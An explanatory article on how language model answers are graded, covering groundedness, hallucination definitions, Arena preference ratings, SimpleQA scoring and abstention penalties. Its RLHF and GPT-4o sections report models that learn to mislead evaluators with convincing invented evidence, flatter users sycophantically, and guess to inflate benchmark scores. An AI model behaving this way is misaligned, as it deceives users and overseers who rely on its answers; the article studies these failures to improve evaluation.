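# Grading language model answers: plausible, correct, grounded, verifiable

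## What it means for an answer to be plausible, correct, grounded or verifiable

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude use language models to answer questions. Developers grade the answers to find out whether a new version is better than the old one, and researchers grade them to see where the models go wrong. Both often report the result as a single figure or word, such as "accuracy" or "reliability". That word can cover several properties, and an answer may have some of them but not others.

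An answer is *plausible* if a reader without special knowledge would take it for true without checking, so plausibility can vary from one reader to the next. An answer is *correct* if its content is true, whether or not any evidence comes with it. An answer is *grounded* if an identified source supports it, so a mistaken source can ground a mistaken answer. An answer is *verifiable* if its actual reader can find out, with the time and skill they have, whether it is right. An answer that a specialist could check in an afternoon may therefore be unverifiable for the person who asked. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, observe that few people who read an AI system's answer are able or willing to check it claim by claim.

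An answer can also be *fit for purpose*, meaning that it serves the use the person asking has for it, which generally takes more than truth. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, a technical report on testing software built around language models, Commey (2026) notes that a technically correct answer can still be unhelpful because it is incomplete, far too long, or a reply to something the user did not mean.

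### An invented example: the Harrow Bridge

Suppose someone asks a language model when the Harrow Bridge opened. In this invented example, the bridge opened in 1932, it is so obscure that a web search turns up nothing useful, and the person has about ten minutes to spend on the question. The model might give any of five answers.

| Answer | Plausible | Correct | Grounded | Verifiable by this reader |
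|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1934", in fluent prose, with no source | yes | no | no | no |
| "1932", with no source | yes | yes | no | no |
| "1931", citing a newspaper article that gives 1931 | yes | no | yes | no |
| "1932", citing a 400-page archive volume without a page | yes | yes | yes | hardly |
| "1932", citing the page in the archive volume and quoting the sentence | yes | yes | yes | yes |

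The reader can open the newspaper article and confirm that it gives 1931, but this only shows that the answer cites the article accurately. The year is still wrong, and the reader is probably more confident in it than before. The archive volume is a better source because it contains the records of the company that built the bridge, which the reader has good reason to trust on a date. A page number and a quotation make a source quick to consult but don't make it reliable, so the reader has to judge its reliability separately.

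The table has no column for fitness for purpose because that depends on who is asking. A pub quiz team needs only "1932". A railway historian who needs the date of the first train cannot use even the answer with the page and the quotation, which has all four properties, because the bridge may have opened to walkers months before any train crossed it.

An answer can have the property in one column without having those in the columns before it. The newspaper answer is grounded but false. If the model had answered "1934" and cited a page that gives the year as 1932, the answer would be wrong and ungrounded but still verifiable, because the reader could discover the mistake within a minute. A model that is right more often does not necessarily make its mistakes easier to spot. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, found that error verifiability, meaning how well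 a model's justifications let readers tell its right answers from its wrong ones, does not follow accuracy. An answer can also have the other properties without being plausible, since a reader who thinks the bridge is Victorian will find the true year hard to believe.

Adding up the columns gives a total that doesn't show which property an answer lacks, and the missing property usually decides whether a particular person can use the answer. With one point for each property, the bare "1932" and the "1931" with its newspaper both score two. Yet only the first wins the quiz, and a writer who must supply a reference for every date can use neither.

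### Claims, entailment, judge models and retrieval

Parts of an answer may be right while others are wrong, so graders often split it into *claims*, single statements that they can judge true or false one at a time. In an example from Commey, a source passage lists stomach irritation, bleeding and, at high doses, kidney problems as side effects of aspirin. A model repeats all three and adds that aspirin helps prevent heart attacks in some patients. The passage supports three of the four claims, so the answer scores 75%. The fourth claim is true and lowers the score only because the passage does not mention it.

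Splitting an answer into claims takes some care. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) requires that each statement make sense by itself. "He was 25 years old" fails because nobody can tell who "he" is. "George Harrison was 25 years old" also fails because it leaves out when; the full version adds that this was his age when his album "Wonderwall Music" was released. The size of a claim also affects the score. Suppose a model writes that the Harrow Bridge opened on 4 May 1932, and the year is right but the day is wrong. A grader who treats the date as one claim will give no credit, while one who separates the day from the year will give half. Splitting must also preserve expressions of doubt. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) warns against collapsing "X is likely true" into "X is true".

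Researchers use *entailment* to decide whether a source supports a claim. A source entails a claim when anyone who accepts the source must accept the claim. The source is called the *premise* and the claim the *hypothesis*, and programs known as natural language inference models estimate the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis. A source may support a claim, contradict it, or do neither. For example, a newspaper that never mentions the Harrow Bridge neither supports nor contradicts a claim that dates the bridge to 1932.

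In practice, the "must" in this definition is looser than it sounds. Rashkin and colleagues ask whether an ordinary listener would agree to the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s the statement. In one of their examples, the source gives the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films, and the statement is that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The listener has to add three numbers and know that these films make up the trilogy. Sarkar and colleagues think that a yes-or-no label hides too much of this reasoning. They gave four commercial systems a made-up company report and asked for the quarter's revenue. One system copied the figure of $847.2 million, another rounded it to "over $847 million", and another took "revenue" to mean the report's "total revenue", which may not be what the user had in mind. All three answers count as supported. Sarkar and colleagues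 would like labels that distinguish quotation, paraphrase, deduction and inference that rests on an unstated assumption. So far this is a proposal, and it is unclear whether annotators could apply the labels consistently.

People can do this checking, but it is slow, and *judge models*, language models that grade other models' answers, now do much of it. A judge model receives the answer, written instructions and something to compare the answer with, such as a source or a *reference answer*, which the test's designers chose in advance as correct. *VeriGraph* (2026), a paper on AI agents for data analysis, prints its instructions in full. One prompt has a model break an answer into minimal standalone claims. Another has a judge mark a claim as supported only if the evidence is sufficient, with a separate mark for evidence that is only relevant. A claim scores zero for support whether the evidence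 is missing, too weak or contradicts it, so a low score under these rules does not show whether an answer was false or only lacked sufficient evidence.

In many systems the sources come from *retrieval*, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model before it answers. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The search may miss the relevant passage, or the model may depart from a passage it was given. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that other systems write the answer first and look for supporting documents afterwards. The documents such a system cites may well support the answer, but the answer cannot have been based on them.

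*EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured both correctness and grounding. It gave eight models the records of intensive-care patients with heart conditions and asked for ranked diagnoses with reasons. A judge model decided whether each diagnosis matched the true one, and an entailment model scored the reasons against the record. Without retrieval or extra training, GPT-oss-20B diagnosed better than Llama-3.2-3B, scoring 46.0 against 37.0 on F1@3, which rates the accuracy and completeness of a model's top three diagnoses out of 100. But by the entailment model's scores, the records supported only 40.2% of GPT-oss-20B's correct diagnoses, compared with 72.5% of the Llama model's. The size of this gap is uncertain because the entailment model may not handle clinical reasoning well. *EvidenceRL* also calls a correct diagnosis a "lucky guess" when the record seems to contradict the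 reasons given for it. That term is too strong, because the score doesn't show how the model arrived at the diagnosis.

Conversely, an answer can be fully supported by the source evidence and still be wrong. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) compares systems that let AI agents store and look up past information. A judge model checked the factual claims in each answer against the source evidence without seeing the reference answers. For the system SimpleMem, 82.3% of answers were fully grounded and 73.6% were both fully grounded and correct, so 8.7% were fully grounded but wrong.

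### Conflicting vocabulary

Research papers use other names for these properties and apply the same name to different ones. A term's meaning usually depends on what the graders compared the answer with.

"Hallucination" is the most confusing of these terms. According to Liu and colleagues, it entered the field through machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, applied it to any part of a summary that the source document does not support, true or not. They called a hallucination *intrinsic* if it misrepresents material in the document and *extrinsic* if it adds material from elsewhere. In this usage, a "factual hallucination" is a true statement that the document does not support. For example, one summary correctly dated a London mayoral election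 to 2016, although the article did not mention the year. The distinction between unsupported and false statements made little practical difference at the time, since over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their sample were false.

Later authors increasingly used "hallucination" to mean plain falsehood. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) still defines it as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes "faithfulness hallucination" from "factuality hallucination", which covers output that conflicts with real-world facts. Maynez and colleagues had used almost the same phrase to mean nearly the opposite. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) object to this drift and measure hallucination only against a model's training data and its input. If a model's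 training data ends in September 2023 and it gives Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics, they consider the answer out of date but not a hallucination. If a document places the 2024 games in the wrong city and the model, asked what the document says, answers "Paris", that is a hallucination, even though Paris did host the games. *HalluScore* (2026) counts a wrong answer as an error rather than a hallucination if the model expresses uncertainty.

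These differences affect results a good deal. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, wrote two of the competing definitions as rules. Let R be the reference answers and c any claim in the model's answer:

- Under the faithfulness rule, the answer is a hallucination if R fails to support some c.
- Under the factual-correctness rule, it is a hallucination if R contradicts some c, or if some c is a specific factual claim and is false.

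The two rules give different results when an answer is right and adds a true detail. If the reference answer is "1932" and a model correctly replies that the Harrow Bridge opened in 1932 and has four spans, the reply fails the faithfulness rule but passes the factual-correctness rule. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers by the factual-correctness rule, then had judge models label the same answers under differently worded prompts. On the 300 answers from one small model, Mistral-7B, the human annotator found 153 hallucinations. The judge GPT-5.4, with a prompt in the spirit of the faithfulness rule, found 297. Its agreement with the human labels was 0.021 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A prompt for the factual-correctness rule raised this to 0.619. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.693 and 0.706 with the same two prompts, so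 the judges evidently differ in how they interpret a loosely worded criterion. When two papers report different hallucination rates, some of the difference may come from their definitions. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) similarly describes comparisons across hallucination benchmarks as partly comparing "definitions rather than methods".

"Faithfulness" has at least as many senses. Maynez and colleagues use it to mean that the document supports the summary, and Commey's 75% for the aspirin answer is a faithfulness score of much the same kind. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) uses it to mean how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning by which a model reached its output, and contrasts this with plausibility, or how convincing people find the explanation. Wallat and colleagues follow that usage in their term "citation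 faithfulness", which means that the model actually used the source it cites. Tamo and colleagues use "faithfulness" for the share of correct predictions that the evidence supports. A system could score well on any one of these and badly on another.

"Factuality" is used more consistently and generally means correctness, judged against some accepted body of knowledge. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave it out of their definition of "attribution". A statement passes their test if the source supports it, and they leave the quality of the source for a separate assessment. Attribution in their sense is therefore very close to grounding. But Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, show that a second research community uses the word for tracing an output to the training data that influenced it. The archive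 page that confirms the year 1932 and the web page from which a model learned it during training could be entirely different documents, and each would count as an attribution under one of these two definitions.

"Grounding" and "verifiable" each have more than one meaning. Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021) found in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* that language researchers use "grounding" for any link between text and data or images, whereas in cognitive science it means the way two speakers establish the shared information they need to understand each other. In the factual-correctness rule of Valjakka and colleagues, a "verifiable" claim is one specific enough to be true or false, such as a name or a date, whether or not a reader can check it.

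## Preference votes and persuasion experiments: measuring plausibility

Researchers rarely measure plausibility under that name. They ask people to pick the better of two answers, rate a single answer, or say how sure they are that an answer is right. When people cannot check the answer, all three methods mostly measure how true and complete it seems. For example, if one reply about the Harrow Bridge gives "1934" in a well-organised paragraph and another gives only "1932", someone who cannot check the date has no reason to choose the correct one.

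### From votes to a ranking

On Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, visitors type a request, read replies from two models and vote for the better one. In 2026 Arena reported more than 82 million votes and more than 10 million users a month. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, who presented the project in *Chatbot Arena*, named human satisfaction as the ultimate measure. But a false answer can also satisfy a reader if it reads well.

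Arena turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry method, which gives each model a single rating, R. The ratings predict how often voters will prefer model A to model B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Software searches for the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. Elo ratings in chess use the same formula, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Only the differences between ratings matter, and Arena describes its choice of scale as cosmetic.

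Suppose voters prefer A to B in 60 of 100 comparisons, and B to C in 60 of 100. Odds of 60 to 40 are 1.5, which gives a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points. If B has a rating of 1000, A gets 1070 and C gets 930. Nobody has compared A with C, but the formula predicts that A would win 69% of those votes. Now suppose 100 people compare them and split evenly. No three ratings can reproduce all these results, and the best fit becomes about 1023 for A, 1000 for B and 977 for C. It predicts that A beats B 53% of the time, although voters preferred A 60% of the time. Perhaps C is better at something that A's admirers don't care about, but a single rating can't represent that.

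The leading models often have similar ratings. LMArena computed ratings from votes on models of 2025 in an example that comes with its ranking software, *Arena-Rank*. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 1124 points, and the tenth model had 1061. On the chess rating scale, a 63-point lead means winning about 59% of votes.

### Why leaderboards adjust for length and formatting

When ratings are this close, a model's habit of writing longer answers can change its rank. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang investigated this in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (August 2024), after users wondered why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. They added an answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists to the rating calculation. For length, they divided the difference between the two answers by their combined length, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens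 (words or pieces of words) differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 differ by 0.33. The calculation estimates each feature's own effect on the votes, and the models' ratings reflect what remains.

Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie for first place on difficult requests.

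The adjustment may remove credit for some quality along with credit for padding. A step-by-step answer is longer and may also be more likely to be right, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate the two effects. The adjustment also does not address false answers that are short and plainly formatted.

Leaderboard operators have since found other influences on votes that are unrelated to content. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began counting votes in May 2026 from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. These votes favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, and Arena now corrects for both biases.

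Developers can also influence a ranking by choosing which scores to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some tested versions privately on Chatbot Arena and reported scores selectively. This can raise a score through luck alone. If a developer tests ten equally good versions, each with a standard error of 8 points, the highest of the ten scores will be about 12 points too high on average. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also found that some companies received far more of the voting data than others, which allowed them to fit their models to the voters' tastes.

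### How sure readers are, and how sure they should be

A vote does not measure how firmly the voter believes the winning answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured this directly in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They showed 301 people in the United States questions with a model's answer and explanation, and each person estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

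A language model's internal probabilities can serve as a measure of its confidence. For the exam questions, Steyvers and colleagues used the probability that the model assigned to its chosen option. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". They did not show readers these probabilities.

Steyvers and colleagues then compared the readers' confidence with the models' in two ways:

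- *Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. If readers are 90% sure of a group of answers and 60% of them are right, the error for that group is 30 points. The *expected calibration error* averages such gaps over all groups, weighted by size.
- *Discrimination* is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The measure, known as AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

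The readers did badly on both. Their AUC was between 0.59 and 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence. They also trusted the exam answers too much. Some of that overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right, and readers had no reason to expect so many mistakes. AUC does not depend on the share of right answers, so the choice of questions is less likely to explain the poor discrimination.

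A second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. The long ones had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34 words. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors. AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference too small to matter much.

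Readers did respond sensibly to expressions of doubt. Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer the model had given a low probability. Both gaps narrowed in these cases. This was a simulation on existing data rather than a trial of a redesigned system, and it did not improve the readers' own answers to the exam questions. Most readers lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

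These were older models and readers without special knowledge. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) used three academics from the research team as raters. They knew what the study was about, but not which chatbot had written which answer. Over three rounds, they graded four chatbots' answers to 23 requests. The first round asked about real events, and the raters scored many separate criteria from 1 to 5. The second covered everyday problems, such as a bus passenger's rights after a delay, and added questions on clarity and satisfaction. The third asked about things that did not exist, and the raters reported errors with a yes or no.

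The evaluators often failed to keep the criteria apart. A comment on correctness might be about depth or bias instead. One evaluator marked down an answer for naming only one public health problem at the 2024 Olympics, although the question had asked for one. Long answers with many references tended to score well even when the references were poor. On the bus question, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and LeChat 386, but Oliveira and colleagues did not find Gemini's information proportionally better.

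In the third round, the team asked about changes to a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini's answer correctly stated that the charter doesn't exist, then listed changes anyway. None of the evaluators reported the problem.

The study is small and mostly descriptive. Oliveira and colleagues believe that the evaluators relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser, but the requests and the forms both changed in every round, so either could be the cause. It is also unclear which chatbots were used, because the text lists ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and LeChat, while an overview table lists Claude and CoPilot instead of the last two. The study is best read as a set of examples of how careful people come to accept a bad answer, and it doesn't estimate how often they do.

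### What happens when developers train on approval

Developers use human judgments to train models as well as to compare them. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people judge a sample of answers, and developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those judgments. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

This rewards whatever raters cannot tell from truth. Let c be the share of a model's answers that are right, a the share of right answers that raters approve, and f the share of wrong answers that they approve. Total approval is

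A = c·a + (1 − c)·f

Training can increase approval (A) by raising the share of answers that are correct (c) or by making wrong answers more convincing, which raises their approval rate (f). If a is the approval rate for correct answers, each extra percentage point of c adds only (a − f)/100 percentage points to A. When raters cannot tell right from wrong, a equals f and greater accuracy does not raise approval. If c is 50%, a is 80% and f is 40%, approval is 60%. Raising f to 65% lifts approval to 72.5%, while achieving the same gain through accuracy alone would require raising c to about 81%. Training can take the easier route of raising f without anyone intending deception.

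Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Llama-2-7B answered questions about stories of around 5,000 tokens, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote programs. Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged the answers about the stories. They could read the story and had three minutes to decide. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

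Training used three set-ups. Two were for the stories, one with a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. The third was for the programs and used passing the two easiest tests as a proxy for human approval. Correctness barely changed in any of the three, but approval rose, and so did the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted.

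| Training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories: judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories: Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs: two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators used the full three minutes on stories both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they had not become careless. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it made up was more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which some of these programs passed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the model became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

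Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found problems in the code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the language model saw only the opening of each story, which in about 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model saw none of the story, so it could only judge how an argument sounded. In terms of the formula, a and f therefore had to be nearly equal. Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original version it had gone from about 52% to about 50%, which is the score for guessing.

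They blame the original result on the missing text, but that cannot be the whole explanation. When they cut the stories again and kept the newer model, it learned little, yet its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. They also reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the experiment with people.

Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. The team points out that cutting long texts is common in training, and explains that it withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

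The results with human evaluators still stand, since people did accept more wrong answers from the trained models. But the critique casts doubt on how often ordinary training produces such models. Its rerun also shows that training on approval can make a model more accurate when the judge can check the answers.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Users' approval misled OpenAI in April 2025. The company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, a tendency known as *sycophancy*.

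OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before release, it tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The company went ahead because of the users' response, so it relied partly on user approval in training the update and again in deciding to release it.

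This is the company's own account, and it does not separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes. The problem also went beyond false answers. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback. People can like a reply at the time and be worse off for it later.

### When raters are good judges

Even so, votes are good evidence of usefulness and clarity as the user sees them, and those qualities are a large part of what people want from a chatbot. Somebody who asks for a shorter version of an email can see at once whether the result is short, clear and what they wanted. On Arena, voters bring their own requests, so they know what they meant, while an outside grader would have to guess. OpenAI still considers thumbs ratings a useful signal, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

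How well a rating reflects truth depends largely on how easily the rater can check the answer. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can paste it in and see whether the total is right. Since June 2026, Arena has used people's behavior as well as their votes, ranking AI agents partly on signals such as whether users download the resulting file or have to try again. These signals are more informative than a first impression, but people also download files that contain mistakes.

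Time also affects how well people judge answers. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the answer key for the stories came from human readers, three to five for each question, who had no time limit. Evaluators made much the same kind of judgment in three minutes, and their results were close to guesswork: they misjudged more than 40% of the answers even before the extra training.

These studies offer little direct evidence for the intuition that expert raters do better. Steyvers and colleagues recruited people who mostly lacked the relevant knowledge, Oliveira and colleagues had only three evaluators, and Wen and colleagues did not compare raters of different ability. The programming students in that last study had relevant skills, had ten minutes and could run the code, but they still accepted nearly half of the trained model's faulty programs.

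## Tests with known answers: measuring correctness

The readers in the experiments above had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing questions, agreeing on a reference answer to each, and counting how many of a model's answers match. The count still depends on how good the reference answers are, how the grader treats replies that are hard to grade, and how abstentions affect the score.

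### How a short-answer test works

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in late 2024, quickly became a standard test of this kind. Its 4,326 short factual questions are mostly on obscure subjects, because models already did well on older trivia collections. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google, 2025) corrected the test and cut it to 1,000 questions. Testers switch off web search because the revised version measures what a model remembers from training, and models with search get nearly all of it right.

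Each question needs one answer that nobody can reasonably dispute. "When did the Harrow Bridge open?" is a poor question because the bridge may have opened to walkers and trains in different years. "In what year did the first train cross the Harrow Bridge?" is better. Real test questions cover facts such as the full birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim and the university where David Hibbett earned his bachelor's degree.

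The writers then set the reference answer. For every SimpleQA question, at least two people each supplied a web page as a source. Sources round numbers differently, so Haas and colleagues added acceptable ranges. For a question about how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, the reference answer is 8,282, and the new version accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. An answer of 8,333, which was wrong under the old instructions, is now correct. Counts up to 50 must still match exactly.

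A judge model compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Its instructions include worked examples for a question about the names of Barack Obama's children:

| Response | Grade |
|---|---|
| Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure | correct |
| Malia | incorrect |
| Malia, Sasha and Susan | incorrect |
| One is Malia, but I'm not sure about the other | not attempted |
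| Three possible pairs of names, with no choice between them | not attempted |

"Malia" alone counts as an error, but "Malia" with an admission of ignorance counts as an abstention. The rule in the last row stops a model from earning credit by listing guesses until one is right. Haas and colleagues found many of the awkward cases by having the judge grade each response ten times and then reading the responses whose grades varied most.

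### What was wrong with SimpleQA

Haas and colleagues removed more than three quarters of the original questions:

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| Keep only one question per source page | 3,095 |
| Remove near-duplicates, by meaning and then by wording | 2,664 |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI companies' use of their content | 1,855 |
| Balance the types of answer and the topics | 1,218 |
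| Remove questions whose sources conflict | 1,073 |
| Remove questions that all the leading models got right | 1,000 |

Much of the problem was repetition. The original had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and almost a third of its questions had dates as answers. A model that was bad at dates or good at Colombian local history therefore got a misleading score.

Only one step in the table concerns whether the reference answers were right. In that step, the team removed 145 of 1,218 questions, about 12%, because their sources disagreed or the question was ambiguous. The team also corrected some answers and kept those questions, so more than 12% had a problem.

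These repairs made the test easier. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0 to 58.4 between the balancing step and the addition of number ranges. Removing the easiest questions brought the score back to 55.6, close to the model's 55.1 on the original test. The test's difficulty is therefore partly a choice, so a score of 55.6 does not mean that the model gets 44% of people's factual questions wrong.

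The way the team chose hard questions may also have affected the ranking. When choosing among similar questions, it preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. As one would expect, GPT-4o then scored 3.5 points lower on the new version than on the old one. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored about 4 points lower, perhaps because they share gaps in knowledge with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

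Other public tests have faulty reference answers. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-language models, mentions an exam question whose official answer gives NATO 15 members, although it now has 32, and an arithmetic problem whose official solution miscounts the coins. The Jais team had three judge models check 15 sets of questions and removed the 5.3% of items that all three marked as flawed. If 5% of a test's official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 95%, so a model that scores 99% has probably seen the official answers.

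### Four ways to score the same responses

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions. Model A answers all of them, and Model B abstains on 40.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 50 |
| Wrong | 40 | 10 |
| Abstained | 0 | 40 |
| Accuracy (share of all questions right) | 60% | 50% |
| F-score | 0.60 | 0.625 |
| Right minus wrong | 20 | 40 |
| Abstentions as a share of all responses that were not correct | 0 | 0.8 |

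A has higher accuracy, but B does better on every other measure. A's lead in accuracy may come entirely from guessing. If B had guessed on the 40 questions it skipped and got a quarter of them right, it would have had 60 right and 40 wrong, the same as A.

The *F-score*, the main measure for SimpleQA, combines two shares. One is the share of all questions that the model got right, which is 0.5 for B. The other is the share of its attempted answers that were right, which is 50 out of 60, or 0.833. The F-score is their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower of the two:

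F = 2 × 0.5 × 0.833 / (0.5 + 0.833) = 0.625

This formula simplifies to F = 2C/(N + M), where C is the number of right answers, N the number of questions and M the number of attempts. One more guess therefore raises the score, on average, if its chance of being right is above F/2. That threshold is about 31% for B, but 10% for a weak model with an F-score of 0.2. Weaker models can therefore raise their F-scores with guesses that would lower a stronger model's score.

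Models that differ widely in how often they attempt an answer and how often they are wrong can therefore have nearly the same F-score. On SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 scored 28.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 28.2. Claude attempted 35.5% of the questions and answered about 16% of all questions incorrectly. Gemini attempted 96.9% and answered about 69% of all questions incorrectly.

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched the AA-Omniscience test in November 2025 to put more weight on errors. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. Some models that ranked well on the company's general ranking did badly on this test because they guessed. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* names MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b among them, while the much older Llama-3.1-405B did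 well.

Models have since improved a good deal. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the current version of the test, 79%, according to Artificial Analysis. The record was 67% when Claude Fable 5.1 held it, and GPT-5.5 led an earlier Artificial Analysis ranking with 57%. The company revised the test during this period, so some of the rise may come from those revisions.

The model with the highest accuracy can still differ from the one with the highest net score. In Artificial Analysis's ranking from the time of Fable 5.1, that model had the highest accuracy, at 67%, but GPT-6 Astra had the higher net score, by 44 to 43. Fable 5.1's scores imply that it answered about 24% of the questions wrong and abstained or answered only in part on about 9%.

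AA-Omniscience also has a *hallucination rate*, the share of a model's non-correct responses that are wrong answers. In the example above, it is 100% for A and 20% for B. The lowest current rate is 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon. A low rate can mislead on its own, because a model that refuses every question has a rate of zero. In the ranking that Fable 5.1 led on accuracy, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declined to answer almost every question.

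### Does scoring by accuracy teach models to guess?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that developers' own tests help keep false answers common. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't infer them from other examples and has to have seen them, preferably often. Under simplified assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate on such facts after this stage will be at least about the share that appeared only once in the text. If 20% of birthdays appeared only once, they expect false answers to at least 20% of birthday questions, even if the text contained no mistakes.

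Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but scoring by accuracy gives developers no reason to train for this. If the model has probability p of being right, an answer scores p points on average and an abstention scores zero, so guessing raises the expected score whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an abstention may score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

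Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to put the rule in the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The average gain from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point, the same as right minus wrong. A threshold of 75% gives a penalty of 3 (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2), and one of 90% gives a penalty of 9.

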